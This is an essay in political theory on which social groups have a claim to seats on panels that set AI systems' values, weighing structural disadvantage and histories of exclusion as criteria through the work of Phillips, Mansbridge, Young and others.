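# Which groups have a claim to be present when AI values are set

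## Why presence arguments need a rule for choosing groups

Group representation means giving members of particular social groups a place on a body that decides for everyone. Maori voters in New Zealand can join a separate electoral roll that elects some members of parliament, and political parties in many countries set quotas for women candidates. Political theorists have long argued about what justifies such arrangements, and the same argument now applies to the newer panels that advise on or help set the values of AI systems. These values are the rules and priorities that developers train into a system, such as which requests it refuses, whose customs it treats as ordinary, and how it answers when people disagree about religion or politics. A single model can serve users in most of the world's countries, and no electorate includes all of them, so whoever convenes a panel on its behaviour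 has to choose the members by some means other than an election.

A population can be divided into groups in endless ways, so anyone who wants members of certain groups to be present has to explain why nationality or disability should entitle a group to a place when eye colour does not.

### Ideas and presence

In *Dealing with difference*, the British political theorist Anne Phillips (1994) contrasted a politics of ideas with a politics of presence, which became the basis of her book *The Politics of Presence* a year later. In a politics of ideas, fair representation depends on which opinions and programmes reach the assembly, and in what strength. Phillips (2000), in *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence*, uses John Stuart Mill as an example. Writing in 1861, Mill wanted minority opinions to have seats in proportion to the number of people who held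 them, and he backed a voting reform that would have let scattered minorities pool their votes across the country. He had no interest in whether the members came from different occupations or social strata. Modern debates over electoral systems are also mostly about representing opinions. Critics of British elections complain that a party can win an overwhelming majority of seats with much less than half the vote, and they could make the same complaint if the members were a perfect social cross-section of the country.

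According to the politics of presence, an assembly that matches voters' opinions exactly may still fail to represent them if members of some social groups are missing. Phillips wants fair representation of both opinions and social groups. In *The politics of presence revisited* (2023), an interview with fellow democratic theorist Asenbaum, she said that the two are "not exclusive alternatives".

Phillips argues that it matters who voices an opinion, not just that somebody does, because representatives have some freedom to decide for themselves. The more freedom they have, the more it matters that they have led different kinds of lives. If every member of a legislature simply carried out a programme that the party had agreed before the election, she concedes, it would hardly matter whether the members were black or white, female or male, since they couldn't change the programme. But few voters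 want that. People expect politicians to keep their main promises, but they also complain when party discipline turns backbenchers into ciphers, and they want representatives who will think before they decide. The judgement of such representatives shapes the result, and it depends on what they know, which depends a good deal on how they have lived. If nearly all the members come from one social group, they will tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge, and the policies will be skewed.

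In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), the American political scientist Jane Mansbridge describes a 1993 dispute in the US Senate. Senator Jesse Helms had attached to an unrelated bill an amendment renewing a United Daughters of the Confederacy design patent that featured the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only black senator, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to reverse their votes that the measure failed. She had almost certainly never mentioned the matter in her campaign, so voters could not have chosen her for her position on it. Mansbridge calls interests like these uncrystallized, meaning that a group has them but they have not yet been expressed in political debate or programmes. She thinks this is one of the situations where presence does the most good.

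Presence does not guarantee any of this. Mansbridge also reports Irene Diamond's finding that in 1970s New Hampshire, which then had the highest share of women legislators of any state, most of those women did not see themselves as acting for women. In Britain, the share of women MPs doubled at the 1997 election, from just over 9% to just over 18%. The Labour government later ended special benefits for single parents. Phillips asks what right the new Labour women would have had to oppose this, since they had stood as Labour candidates and had no obvious mandate for anything else.

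Members of an AI panel usually have no party or manifesto, so they rely on their own judgement about questions that few politicians have campaigned on, such as whether a chatbot should contradict a user's religious belief. By Phillips's reasoning, the make-up of such a panel should matter more than that of a parliament whose members vote with their party, provided that experience shifts people's judgement on these questions.

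### Left-handers and redheads

The classic objection comes from American health policy. Through the *National Health Planning and Resources Development Act of 1974*, which became law in January 1975, the U.S. Congress launched 205 local health planning agencies. Doctors and hospitals have far more at stake in health planning than the average patient, and they attend meetings. Congress tried to balance their influence by requiring that health care consumers make up between 51 and 60 percent of each board and be "broadly representative of the social, economic, linguistic, and racial populations" of the area. Neither Congress nor the health department specified how boards should achieve this. By December 1977 the Act had led to eighteen lawsuits, five of which involved consumer representation.

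Marmor and Morone (1980), in *Representing Consumer Interests*, attribute the confusion to the idea that a board should mirror the population. Just as a mapmaker must choose whether to show rainfall, altitude or dialects, whoever designs a board must choose which characteristics it will reflect, since sixteen or eighteen consumers cannot mirror a million people in every respect. "Common sense rebels at representing left-handers or redheads," they write, and then ask about Lithuanians, Italians, Jews and the uneducated. Mansbridge quotes and answers an almost word-for-word version of the passage from a 1981 article by Morone and Marmor.

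The lawsuits partly support them. In Texas, the plaintiffs argued that only three of forty-one consumer members had incomes below the area's median. A district court ruled that between sixteen and twenty-five of them must have incomes below the mean. An appeals court then rejected that approach, along with the view that only a poor person can represent the poor. In California, white plaintiffs claimed that minorities had captured their board. Marmor and Morone conclude from the California case that a board is meant to let groups argue about health policy, and that it fails if they spend their effort fighting over seats. They want the federal government to name the eligible groups beforehand.

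Their own list includes the poor, women, the aged and any sizeable racial or linguistic group. A group qualifies if it has health interests of its own, and they doubt that people with little schooling would qualify.

Marmor and Morone show that likeness alone cannot determine which groups to choose, because redheads resemble one another just as poor people do. They do not show that nothing else could, and they use a test themselves. Mansbridge says that many theorists have treated the question about left-handers as unanswerable, but she thinks it has a fairly easy answer in what a given decision means for each group. Still, people who list groups need a reason for their choices, and they have trouble giving one. Marmor and Morone admit that they have "no systematic rationale" for choosing among affected interests. Phillips also admits to "a certain pragmatism", since she put gender, ethnicity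 and race first partly to avoid clouding the case with too many groups.

### Samples and chosen groups

Mansbridge separates two designs that critics of mirror representation often treat as one. In microcosmic representation, the whole body is a small-scale sample of the population, which in practice requires a lottery or something close to one. John Adams and the Anti-Federalists, who opposed the US Constitution, held this ideal in the eighteenth century. Selective representation keeps the ordinary process of election or appointment, but designers raise the number of members from chosen groups that the process leaves out, for example by reserving seats, redrawing districts or changing the names on a party list.

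Only selective representation requires anyone to choose groups. Suppose organisers draw a thousand people at random from a country in which one person in ten is left-handed. About a hundred left-handers will turn up, and so will redheads and the uneducated in something near their real numbers, though nobody wrote any of them on a list. Under selective representation somebody has to write the list, and must be ready to say why redheads are not on it. (Small lotteries blur the line somewhat. Chance can leave a minority out of a small body altogether, and organisers who use quotas to prevent that are choosing groups again.)

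Mansbridge adds that selective representation is necessary, if at all, only where something in the existing process pushes a group's numbers below what chance would give. Without that, the membership would roughly match the population. Selection is therefore a correction, and anyone who proposes it ought to be able to say what lowered the group's numbers.

Each design has a drawback. Mansbridge expects a random sample of citizens to have less skill and training than elected lawmakers, though her experience with New England town meetings leads her to think they would make a plausible assembly, if not an ideal one. She thinks selective representation would lose almost no talent, as long as the reasons for a group's absence are unrelated to its members' ability to do the job. Its drawback is that someone has to choose which groups to include.

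### What a claim to presence is

A group has a claim to presence when there is a reason for its members to sit on a body, and the people who set up the body must respond to that reason. If they leave the group out, they owe it an explanation. A good explanation may be that seats are scarce and another group has a stronger case.

Selecting representatives by group can also do enough harm to outweigh a group's claim. Mansbridge's greatest worry is essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share one nature that nobody outside it can understand. Reserving seats for women can encourage people to think that any woman can speak for all women and that no man can. Voters may also stop checking on a representative who resembles them. One black member of Congress told the political scientist Carol Swain that black voters' "shameless loyalty" to incumbents meant they weren't vigilant about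 his performance. Mansbridge still gives a "contingent" yes to this kind of selection, concluding that the harms are worth accepting under particular historical conditions, such as deep distrust between groups.

A claim to presence is weaker than a right to a fixed number of seats. Mansbridge says that when a body only deliberates, one member per group (threshold presence) is enough in theory, because the relevant facts and perspectives only need to come up. In practice, she thinks disadvantaged groups often need seats in line with their numbers (proportional presence), because people voice minority views more readily when they have company, much of the work happens in separate committees, and no single member can convey a group's internal disagreements. When a body settles conflicts of interest by voting, she thinks fairness requires proportional presence. On a global body there are soon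 too few seats for this, since each seat on a panel of forty would represent about two hundred million people.

A veto goes further still, and Iris Marion Young, another theorist of group representation, proposed in 1990 that disadvantaged groups should have one. Mansbridge grants that vetoes can hold a partnership together when the parties would otherwise refuse to cooperate, but she objects that they favour the status quo. Vetoes also bring back the question of which groups deserve them, and the answer matters more here.

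Being present as a member of a group also doesn't make someone its delegate. Phillips prefers to spread seats more evenly among people from different groups, without having each group choose and instruct its own spokesperson, because delegates tend to be confined to their group's concerns. She accepts that this leaves accountability loose, so a woman on the body has no obligation to speak up for women. Marmor and Morone think this invites tokenism, because an official who may appoint any member of a group can choose one who will cause no trouble. They would let organisations select and monitor the representatives. Starr, in *Changing the Balance of Power in American Medicine*, thinks this is an improvement but points out that somebody must then decide which organisations get that role.

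### Global AI panels

A global AI panel is a body with members from many countries that advises on or sets how AI systems should behave or be governed. Some are appointed expert bodies, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Governments, an international organisation or a company choose the members by name, and the members decide what their reports conclude but cannot make anyone act on them. Others are public-input exercises, in which an AI company, often with a research or civic partner, asks people how a system should behave, through surveys, online votes or group discussions. Participants control only their answers, since the company chooses the questions and decides whether to use any of the answers in the rules it trains its models on. In a citizens' assembly, organisers draw ordinary people by lot, give them time with experts and briefing material, and have them vote on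 recommendations. The members decide what to recommend, but whoever commissioned the assembly decides what to do with the recommendations.

These panels usually advise, while companies control training and governments control the law. Because a seat is mostly a chance to be heard, threshold presence is easier to defend here than in a legislature, but the seat is also worth less. Marmor and Morone hold that representatives who cannot affect policy are only symbols. That description would fit the participants if a company collected opinions from forty countries and changed nothing, however well it chose them.

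Anyone who appoints experts by name is practising selective representation, whether or not they think of it that way, and so is a company that chooses which countries and languages a survey covers. Four criteria have been proposed for choosing groups. Under structural disadvantage, a group counts if ordinary rules, markets and habits keep putting its members at a disadvantage. Under past exclusion, it counts if those in power used to shut its members out of political life. Under social salience, it counts if people's perception of who belongs to it shapes how they treat one another across many settings. Under stakes, it counts if the decision could do its members particular good or harm. The rival proposal is to name no groups and choose participants by lot, so that chance determines which traits are represented.

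## Structural disadvantage as the criterion

Anyone who reserves seats for women or disabled people but not for redheads needs a reason for the difference. One reason is that the ordinary running of society keeps putting women and disabled people at a disadvantage. Iris Marion Young gave the fullest version of this argument in her 1990 book *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, and a later collection reprinted its key chapter, *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014). She was partly responding to the philosopher George Sher, who held that there are "as many groups as there are combinations of people", so special attention to racial or sexual groups is mere favouritism.

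### Groups, aggregates and associations

Young replies that Sher has confused social groups with aggregates. An aggregate is any set of people classified by some attribute, such as their eye colour, the make of their car or the street they live on. Its members need not know or care that they belong to it. An association is a formal institution, such as a club, a company or a trade union. People set up or join associations, usually by choice, with their identities already formed.

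Young defines a social group as a set of people whose culture, practices or way of life distinguish them from at least one other group, and who feel some affinity with each other as a result. Nobody founds a social group, and people usually find that they already belong to it. It also shapes them, including how they reason and express feeling. Young says that skin colour alone doesn't make someone a member of the group Black Americans, since some fairly light-skinned people identify as Black, and that shared social status, the history that comes with it and self-identification matter more. People can move from one group to another, as anyone who lives long enough does by becoming old, but they experience this as a change in who they are.

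On this account, redheads are an aggregate unless other people start treating them as a kind of person. But being a social group is not enough to justify a claim to representation. Young's example is Roman Catholics in the United States, who have distinct practices and affinities but are no longer oppressed. A group counts as oppressed if it suffers at least one of five conditions.

### Five forms of oppression

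Young uses "oppression" as activists have since the 1960s, to cover the harm that well-meaning people do by following ordinary rules, habits and market incentives, as well as tyranny. She adds that even when nobody intends the harm, every oppressed group has another group that is privileged in relation to it. New laws or rulers alone won't end oppression, because economic, political and cultural institutions keep reproducing it. She doubts that one definition could fit every oppressed group, from American Indians to old people, so she describes five forms.

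Exploitation is the steady transfer of the results of one group's work to benefit another. Young extends Marx's idea beyond the factory. In most of the world's farming systems, she says, men take to market the goods that women have produced, and often keep all the income. Marginalisation happens when the labour system cannot or will not use some people, such as workers who lose their jobs before old age and never find new ones. Money does not end it, since an old person with a comfortable income may still be bored and lose self-respect. Powerlessness is the situation of workers outside the professions, who take orders, rarely give them, and have little chance to develop their skills.

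Masashi Oba (2022), in *流動的な集団代表の実現に向けて（1）*, a Japanese study of Young's proposal, describes the other two forms. Under cultural imperialism, the dominant group's experience passes for everyone's. Other groups' outlooks are overlooked, while stereotypes, such as that of the promiscuous gay man, still mark their members as different. Violence includes beatings, sexual assault, harassment and ridicule when the only motive is to hurt or humiliate a member of the group. Even members who are never attacked spend effort avoiding attacks. Of the five forms, cultural imperialism bears most directly on AI values, because a model that treats one society's customs as ordinary makes other societies' customs look like deviations.

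### Seats for oppressed groups only

Young wanted public bodies to provide specific representation for oppressed groups, for four reasons that Oba sets out. Without it, privileged people set the agenda because they have more resources. They also tend not to protect the interests of oppressed people, who therefore need a guaranteed voice. Facing people with different experiences forces everyone to defend their demands as just, when they might otherwise mistake their own viewpoint for a universal one. The body also learns more, so it should make wiser decisions. Only the first two reasons depend on oppression. A body would learn something from almost any group it had left out, including Catholics, so the gain in knowledge cannot by itself explain why Young reserves specific representation for oppressed groups. She does so because she thinks privileged groups already get a hearing.

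According to Oba, Young explained in a later book, *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), that people in a similar social position share a perspective, meaning the experience, information and knowledge that come with the position. They need not have the same opinions or interests. Two single mothers may disagree about welfare cuts, yet both know what a benefits office demands of its clients. If Young is right, a panel cannot replace a group's members with a poll of their opinions, and it should not reject a candidate for disagreeing with the group's usual views. But her claim also becomes harder to check, because surveys measure opinions much more easily than perspectives.

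### Structures of power

To decide which groups qualify, Phillips looks for characteristics that structures of power have turned into "sources of disadvantage and oppression", and says that intervention is most urgent there. A trait may therefore count in one place and not in another, as religion does in Northern Ireland but mostly not in the rest of the United Kingdom. She thinks that refusing to use categories would make things worse. If women are disadvantaged because others categorize them as women, someone who sees only individuals cannot describe the problem or offer any remedy except to wait and see.

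She admits that quotas are harder to run for race and ethnicity than for gender, partly because it is harder to say who belongs to each group and partly because a category like "Asian" soon divides into Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi.

She is less sure about sexuality and class. She wonders whether she left out sexuality because no comparable structure of power exists, because nobody knows the numbers, or merely out of the pragmatism she admits to. By her own test, only the first would be a good reason. Class troubles her more. A test about structures of power could hardly omit working-class people, but including them would mean confronting the belief that politics needs professional expertise. She also worries that measures to bring in women or ethnic minorities mostly help middle-class professionals, who already resemble the people in office.

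Young's account of powerlessness helps to explain why this happens. She writes that powerless people often express themselves awkwardly in public or bureaucratic settings and do not command respect. They therefore do badly in any selection that rewards confident speech. An expert AI panel makes this worse, because its organisers recruit by professional standing. Such a panel could include members of every disadvantaged group that Phillips names and still have nobody whose job is to follow orders.

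In an interview she and Asenbaum published in 2023, Phillips said that she would no longer give gender, race and multiculturalism a chapter each, as she had in 1995. She had treated them as parallel but separate concerns, whereas theorists now pay more attention to how forms of disadvantage combine and conflict. She also thought that her early work had assumed rather stable identities and had not dealt very well with class. These changes make it harder to assign seats one trait at a time. If a panel's only woman is white and its only black member is a man, nobody on it knows first-hand how race and sex combine in a black woman's life. But a seat for every combination is impractical, because five traits with two values each already produce thirty-two combinations, and nationality has far more than two values.

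### Is a social group a clear enough idea?

A test for disadvantage requires a way of defining groups. In *Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups*, a critic argues that Young's way produces arbitrary and inconsistent categories and essentialises some of them. The critic prefers the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account, in which people must, roughly, be jointly committed to something to count as a "we".

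The charge of inconsistency has some force. Young says that a sense of identity defines a social group, but she also says that outsiders can identify a group whose members have no such sense. Her case is Vichy France, where some Jews were so assimilated that they had no specifically Jewish identity until others marked them as Jews. Similarly, she lists churches among the associations and Roman Catholics among the social groups. (She could answer that people can join the institution as adults but usually grow up in the way of life.)

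Gilbert's account would be a poor rule for allocating seats, though it may be tidier. The assimilated Jews of Vichy France were in danger before they thought of themselves as a "we". A panel that required a shared commitment would favour groups that had already organised and miss people whom others force into a category.

Young later changed her account. In a 1994 essay on gender, which Oba discusses, she borrowed Jean-Paul Sartre's idea of a series. People waiting for a bus have in common only their relation to the bus and to the customs of using it. If the bus doesn't come, they may start to complain together or share a taxi, and some of them then become a group. Young treats women as a series in this sense, and feminist organisations as groups that form within the series but never include all women. The Danish political scientist Drude Dahlerup, in a comment printed with Phillips's lecture,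 objects that gender is nothing like a bus queue, because it structures people's whole lives in every known culture.

Dahlerup is right that the bus queue understates how much gender matters, but the idea of a series still suits a structural criterion better than Young's 1990 definition did. People belong to the same series if rules and habits place them in the same position, whether or not they feel any affinity. Redheads would still not qualify, because few rules or habits depend on red hair.

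### Kymlicka's two grounds

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka defends minority rights from within liberalism. His *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) gives two grounds for group seats, systemic disadvantage and a claim to self-government, which national minorities such as indigenous peoples typically make. Seats based on disadvantage are temporary in principle, because the reason for them disappears if the disadvantage does. Seats based on self-government have no natural end, because a people's claim to govern itself is not a disadvantage to be removed. Oba thinks that Kymlicka's ground of self-government is fairly clear, but that his ground of disadvantage is not strict enough to show which other groups meet it.

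According to Oba, Young held that group representation should be a permanent institution, even though the groups entitled to it may change. Dahlerup favors temporary quotas, because a measure against present barriers does not require anyone to settle what women have in common. But she warns against ending them too early. The Danish Social Democrats dropped their quotas for women in 1996, at the urging of the party's younger women, and at the next European election four middle-aged men headed the party's list.

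Kymlicka objected that Young's list takes in most of the population. As Oba gives them, her candidates for representation in American policy-making were women, black people, Native Americans, Spanish-speaking Americans, Asian Americans, gay men and lesbians, unskilled workers, the poor, the young, the old, and disabled people. Women are about half the country, so even if only half of the men belong to any of the other groups, the list covers about three-quarters of the population. Because it includes both the young and the old, nearly everyone qualifies at some age.

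A long list is consistent with Young's argument, since most people will be underrepresented when a small, privileged section of society holds most of the seats. But it makes her criterion much less useful to someone with few seats to fill, who needs to know which groups can be left out. Her reply to the worry about endless claims, which is to restrict seats to oppressed groups, does not help with this. In a 1994 article with Wayne Norman, Kymlicka also warned of a politics of grievance, in which leaders work to persuade others that their group is disadvantaged instead of working to overcome the disadvantage. Leaders are more tempted to do this when there are fewer seats.

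### Ranking and counting

One way to shorten the list is to rank groups by how badly off they are. Young accepts that groups do not suffer to the same extent, but she thinks disputes over whose oppression is graver have been fruitless, and her five forms of oppression are meant to avoid them. Her own examples are hard to rank because there is no common unit for comparing the harms. She says white workers with jobs are exploited and powerless, while gay men face severe cultural imperialism and violence but are not exploited or powerless as gay men.

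Ranking groups is easier within a single form of disadvantage, because an organiser can compare their rates of assault or unemployment. Someone must then decide which form matters for the panel. For a panel on how chatbots describe different cultures, cultural imperialism seems the obvious choice. But then much of the choice of groups depends on the panel's subject, and only part of it on structural disadvantage.

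Another way is to require several forms at once, much as the political theorist Melissa Williams looks for several marks together before she calls a group marginalised. Young requires only one. If the minimum were two, employed white workers and gay men would both still qualify, but at three both would drop out. Women would still qualify, since on Young's account they do unpaid or underpaid work that benefits men, live with stereotypes and face sexual violence. A minimum of three would therefore still cover at least half the population while excluding a small group that suffers severely in two ways. The count also depends on how Young divided the forms. If she had treated powerlessness as part of exploitation, which she considered closely related, employed white workers would have only one form and would not meet even a minimum of two.

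### A borderline case

Protestant fundamentalists in the United States are a hard case for this criterion. Stephen Macedo, one of the critics Oba discusses, argued that they too could claim to be victims of stereotypes and cultural marginalisation.

Many fundamentalists have low-paid jobs, but nobody takes the fruits of their work because of their faith, so they are not exploited in Young's sense. Any powerlessness they experience also comes from their jobs, not their faith. They are not marginalised in Young's sense either, because employers generally hire them. Violence is harder to rule out, since attacks on churches do happen, but it would be difficult to show that fundamentalists in general live under threat for being fundamentalists.

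Fundamentalists have a real argument that they suffer the remaining form of oppression, cultural imperialism. They can say that universities and the entertainment industry portray them as ignorant and treat a secular outlook as neutral. But several of the country's public holidays are Christian, and in some towns fundamentalists set the norms. The result depends on which culture one takes to be dominant, and whether one looks at a town, a profession or the whole country. Since Young requires only one form of oppression, they may well qualify.

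Oba describes two other critics who think Young's criterion is flawed because of the groups it would include. Ronald Beiner says that religious extremists in Israel would count as culturally marginalised under her principles. Nancy Fraser says the same of neo-Nazi skinheads, who would count as suffering both marginalisation and cultural imperialism.

One weak defense of Young is that people despise fundamentalists for their beliefs, which are open to criticism, and not for their way of life. Young defines a group by its way of life, and religious belief is a large part of that. Her later distinction between perspectives and opinions supports a better defense. A fundamentalist with a seat could tell a panel what it is like when educated people treat one's faith as a joke, which is useful to know when deciding how a chatbot should talk about religion. The panel would not have to accept any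 of the member's doctrines. This defense does not justify a seat for skinheads. Their group exists largely to deny other people's equal standing, so excluding them requires a further rule, which the five forms do not contain.

### Leaving the list to political dispute

Oba concludes that no refinement of the criterion will settle every case, and that the list should stay provisional and open to challenge. A criterion still helps because it gives people grounds to defend or contest a claim. Young regarded her list, which omits transgender people, as incomplete and specific to the United States of her time. Drawing on the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, Oba adds that people can live in subordination for a long time before anyone describes it as oppression, so a fixed list will always miss somebody. Under Oba's proposal for "fluid" group representation, activists, ordinary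 members and outsiders would keep arguing over which groups belong.

The difficulty is deciding who takes part in that argument. Michael Kenny, another critic, points out that a body made up of group representatives first needs a constitutional convention to choose the groups, and the convention's members must be chosen too. Young recognised the problem, but Oba finds that she did not say what kind of institution should solve it.

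In a democracy the difficulty is serious but manageable, because a group missing from the list can campaign, sue or vote. People have far fewer ways to challenge a global AI panel. A company or an international organisation draws up the list, and a group whose own government stops it from organising may have nobody to complain to. The organisers could publish the list with their reasons, invite objections, and revise it before each new panel. This would be better than a list nobody can contest, but most of the objections would come from groups with staff, money and good English. Young's powerless workers would be among the least likely to write in.

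## Histories of exclusion as the criterion

A history of exclusion is an attractive criterion for choosing groups because it is harder to dispute than present oppression. If the law once barred a group's members from voting, the statutes survive as evidence, whereas people can keep arguing about whether a group is oppressed today, as the case of American fundamentalists shows. In the late 1990s, Mansbridge and Melissa Williams each made such a history part of a test, though neither relied on history alone.

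### Mansbridge's screen

Mansbridge sets out her test in her 1999 article as a series of questions. She asks whether the group has a smaller share of seats than chance would give it, and what in the electoral process has lowered the number. She then asks whether the group's members think they can represent themselves adequately, and whether dominant groups have ever intentionally made it difficult or illegal for them to do so. If the answer is yes each time, the group "appears to be a good candidate" for selective representation.

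Women in the United States meet the criterion. *Exclusion by Design* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2023) reports that men still held well over half of each party's seats in the House of Representatives in 2020. Women campaigned for generations to vote and hold office, so many of them thought they could represent themselves. Until 1920, many states denied them the vote by law.

Left-handers do not meet the criteria. Nobody has shown that they are scarcer in legislatures than in the population. Even if somebody did, and left-handers thought themselves fit for office, they would still fail the test of deliberate exclusion. Schools did force left-handed children to write with their right hands, sometimes cruelly, but not to keep them out of politics.

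For Mansbridge, evidence of strong prejudice is enough, even without a discriminatory law. She notes that discrimination against gay men and lesbians was so strong that nobody needed a law to keep them out of politics.

She looks at past exclusion for two reasons. First, it is evidence about the present. If one group could once legally forbid another to take part in politics, the forces that made this possible probably still work through informal habits and networks. Second, a society owes more to people it shut out on purpose than to people who happen to be absent. Looking at the past also reduces the risk of essentialism, because it explains a group's seats by what others did to its members, without any claim about their shared nature.

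The screen's weak point is its question about self-confidence. The question sensibly excludes small children, who need adults to speak for them, but it can also exclude people who have come to believe, because they were excluded, that they are unfit to govern. Mansbridge describes a similar effect in sport, where she says most American women before the 1970s expected to be poor athletes because everyone else expected it of them. If women had absorbed the same lesson about politics, they would have answered no, and the screen would have rejected them because of their past exclusion. An organiser could avoid this by asking whether a group's members think they could do the job with some training and support.

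### Four contexts

A group that passes the screen is a candidate for seats. Mansbridge describes four situations in which the benefits of those seats are most likely to outweigh the drawbacks.

A group and the people who decide for it may mistrust each other. In 1970 Senator Birch Bayh, a strong supporter of the Equal Rights Amendment, suggested rewording it along the lines of the Fourteenth Amendment. The women campaigning for the amendment refused because they thought the new wording was weaker. They already distrusted Bayh, and a young male member of his staff reportedly called them "hysterical". Mansbridge believes that Bayh's wording would have removed an uncertainty that later helped to defeat the amendment in the states, and that the campaigners would have trusted a progressive woman senator as their mentor. Nobody can check this, and she allows that such a senator might have agreed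 with them to keep the original text.

Claudine Gay found that black Americans were more likely to contact their representative in Congress if the representative was black. But Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study with women and found no such difference. The law had excluded both groups, so an organiser can't tell from a history of exclusion how much mistrust is left.

Another context is uncrystallized interests, where history matters least and what counts is how new the issues are. Mansbridge's example is Eastern and Central Europe after communism, where hundreds of new parties were struggling to define themselves and one in Poland called itself Party X.

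A third ground for a group's claim to be present is widespread doubt that its members are able to rule. If the law once kept a group from voting, people may read its continued absence from office as a sign that its members are not suited to governing. Seeing members of the group in office can change that impression. In 1989 a black member of the Arkansas House of Representatives said he helped black candidates in local races to dispel "the myth that some white kids might have" about who could serve at the courthouse. Mansbridge cares more about changing the minds of the advantaged than about giving the disadvantaged role models, because the advantaged have more power. She also warns that a group that keeps pointing to its past exclusion makes it harder for others to see its members as full equals now.

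Finally, a government may have low legitimacy among members of a group, meaning they are less ready than others to accept its decisions as binding. Seeing people like themselves in office can make them feel as though they had taken part. Clayton and colleagues report from their earlier survey research that people regard all-male decision-making bodies as less legitimate than gender-balanced ones. But Mansbridge (2023), in *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited*, accepts the political scientist Katherine Tate's point that black constituents feel better represented by black representatives without coming to trust the wider system more.

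In a footnote to the 1999 article, Mansbridge says that past discrimination is usually responsible for three of these conditions: mistrust, doubts about ability and low legitimacy. If history matters only as evidence of these conditions, an organiser could replace it with a good survey, since surveys can measure trust and legitimacy directly. History remains necessary only if past exclusion itself entitles a group to redress. Mansbridge uses both ideas but sets strict conditions for the second. Anyone who claims seats as reparation must establish a history of intentional injustice and show that seats are the best way to redress it.

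### Williams and memory

In *Voice, Trust, and Memory* (1998), Melissa Williams gives history a larger role. She is concerned with marginalised ascriptive groups, which have four features: social and political inequality follows the lines of membership, members do not usually experience belonging as voluntary, they do not usually experience it as something they can change, and the wider society attaches negative meanings to the group.

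A group must have all the marks. Redheads did not choose their hair colour, cannot permanently change it, and put up with some teasing, but no pattern of social or political inequality follows hair colour. Members of a small political party may lose every vote and attract plenty of scorn, but they can leave the party.

Among groups of this kind, Williams finds the strongest claim in those that face inequality today and whose members remember a history of discrimination. People who share that memory interpret their present treatment in its light, so they can voice a view of the present that others lack, and they have grounds not to trust outsiders to act for them. Requiring both conditions excludes groups whose gap in income or political office might come from chance or their own choices, as well as groups whose harm ended long ago. Several American colonies restricted Catholics' political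 rights, for example, but Catholics now hold at least their proportional share of seats in Congress.

Mansbridge notes that these two conditions, used alone, would make candidates of Asians, Latinos, 18- to 21-year-olds and people without property. The last two groups fit the record because Americans under 21 could not vote in most states until 1971, and early state laws commonly limited the vote to men with property. Both groups also seem to pass her own test, since they are scarce in legislatures and lawmakers deliberately kept them from voting.

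Williams's marks work better for the young, because everyone who reaches 18 leaves the group within a few years, so membership plainly changes. People without property are a harder case. They can acquire some, but many never will and may reasonably experience their position as fixed. The historical test therefore depends on first settling what kind of group can qualify, much as Young's five forms of oppression relied on her distinction between groups and aggregates.

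### Groups without a record

An organiser who insists on a history of deliberate exclusion will pass over groups too new to have one, such as the workers who rate chatbot answers for a living so that companies can train models on the ratings. These workers have an interest in how the systems behave, since some of them spend their days reading the worst output, yet few of them sit on panels. But their job in its present form is only a few years old, and nobody had reason to keep them out of politics.

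Mansbridge's contexts would serve new groups better than her screen, because their interests are clearly uncrystallized, with no party having a programme about them. The two parts of her account therefore give different answers for these groups, and she doesn't say which should prevail. The contexts are the better guide for a panel that mainly deliberates, because she justifies presence there by what members can add to the discussion, and new groups may have the most to add.

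Other groups are old but were never organised enough for rulers to see a need to bar them. Rulers write laws against people who threaten to vote or assemble, and historians rely heavily on those laws and on what a group's own leaders wrote down. Live-in domestic servants, isolated in their employers' houses, had little chance to organise or to leave such records. Mansbridge's allowance for prejudice helps only where the prejudice left evidence, so the criterion tends to favour groups that were once strong enough to be seen as a threat.

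A group can also come to need presence for reasons that have little to do with past exclusion. In her 2023 essay, Mansbridge describes growing mistrust between working-class voters and their representatives. She cites Nicholas Carnes on the falling number of legislators from working-class backgrounds, and Thomas Piketty on how the decline of unions and industry left educated people in control of left-wing parties in the United States, Britain and France. The mistrust is recent, even though all three countries ended property restrictions on voting long ago and workers' legal position improved.

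Mansbridge (2015), in *Should Workers Represent Workers?*, extended her argument to workers. It now seemed clear to her from the evidence that legislators from working-class backgrounds represent working-class constituents better than other legislators do, when more than recorded votes is considered. She still thought the disadvantages of such representation were most worth accepting in particular historical contexts, but "historical" there can refer to the present as easily as to an old injustice.

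### Exclusion in bad faith

In 2023 the journal *Politics & Gender* published a set of essays on Mansbridge's article. In their introduction, *Reevaluating the Contingent "Yes"*, Dovi and Wolbrecht (2023) noted that other scholars had cited the article more than 2,800 times in twenty years. The sharpest challenge came from Clayton and colleagues, who think Mansbridge was too optimistic about the people in power.

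Clayton and colleagues distinguish path-dependent exclusion from exclusion in bad faith. Path-dependent exclusion is what old barriers leave behind, such as a shortage of women with political experience, and it should shrink as time passes and opportunities spread. People who exclude in bad faith want to keep a group out now because they regard its lower standing as part of a proper political order. Clayton and colleagues point to a photograph from the Trump administration in which Vice President Pence and members of the House Freedom Caucus discussed removing maternity coverage from the Affordable Care Act, with no woman or person of colour among them.

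The main benefits Mansbridge describes depend on advantaged people learning from the newcomers, and people who exclude in bad faith do not want to learn. They may still include a few members of the group who agree with them. Clayton and colleagues give the appointment of Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court as an example. They favour quotas because milder measures, such as training courses, bring in more candidates but guarantee no seats. Including more members of the group also makes it harder to fill every seat with people who accept the existing order.

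They support this with figures for the House. Between 1999 and 2020 the Democratic members went from 81 to 62 percent male and from 74 to 57 percent white. In 2020 the Republicans were still 94 percent male and 95 percent white. The gap shows that time alone does not bring in excluded groups. It does not prove intent, because the parties also draw on different voters and pools of candidates.

Mansbridge's test easily covers exclusion in bad faith, since she asks whether dominant groups have *ever* made representation difficult, which includes today. Such exclusion is a bigger problem for her remedy, because she called permanent quotas relatively undesirable and preferred arrangements that are easy to change.

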